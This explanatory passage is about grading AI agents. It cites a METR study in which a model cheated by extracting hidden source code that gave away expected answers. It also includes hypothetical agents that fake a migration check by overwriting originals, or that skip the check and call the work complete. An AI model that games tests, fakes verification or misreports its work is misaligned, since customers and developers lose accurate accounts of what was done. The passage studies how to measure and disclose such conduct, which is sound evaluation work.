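How a grader treats cheating can matter more than any of these choices. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways:

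| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

All three estimates come from the same runs, yet the highest is more than 20 times the lowest. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts isn't neutral, because it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that the estimate most depended on.

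An agent could cheat on the migration by overwriting the originals with the moved copies, so that a comparison finds no differences. Suppose an agent keeps 60 of 100 promises, breaks 20 and fakes the check in the other 20. Its score is 60% if the faked checks count as failures, 75% if the grader leaves them out and 80% if they count as successes. Counting them as failures is right for promises, because the customer never received a real check. The grader should also report the number of faked checks with the result, since an agent that fakes a fifth of its work is more dangerous than one that openly leaves it undone.

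### A report on the migration

Suppose the customer had said that he would send invoices from the new system on Monday, so the check was essential, and the agent skipped it to work on its own task. The grader could report the result like this:

| Entry | Finding |
|---|---|
| Promise | Move the records, check each one against its original, update the guide and notify the staff by Friday |
| Releases and changes | None |
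| Verdict | Not kept |
| Degree | 80 of 100 by weight |
| Essential parts missed | The check |
| Reason | Deliberate omission: both systems were available, and the log shows work on another task but no attempt at the check |
| Disclosure | None: the closing message called the migration complete |
| Cure | None by Monday morning |
| Rule-breaking | None found; a faked check would count as a missing part |
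| Evidence | Programs checked the records, the logs and the messages; a language model from a different family than the agent's judged the guide |
| Uncertainty | The latest audit found that this judge passes one outdated guide in ten |

The report gives the verdict and the degree of completion separately because the customer can use both. He learns that the agent broke its promise but did most of the work, with one step left to finish before Monday. The reason for the failure matters more to the developer, who has to decide whether to repair a tool or change the reward. The report also has a separate line for disclosure, whether or not the agent earns credit for it.

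If the grader can't tell whether the guide matches the new system, it should give the degree as 65 to 80 and mark that finding as unclear. Dong and colleagues did this for 3.3% of their runs instead of forcing a verdict.

A summary of many promises needs the same entries, given as counts. Suppose one agent keeps 60 of 100 promises in full and ignores the rest, while another does everything except the check every time. The first has an average degree of 60 and the second has 80, but the second has never kept a promise. The summary should put the number kept in full next to the average degree, followed by how many promises lacked an essential part, how many of the omissions were deliberate, and how many the agent disclosed before the grader found them.
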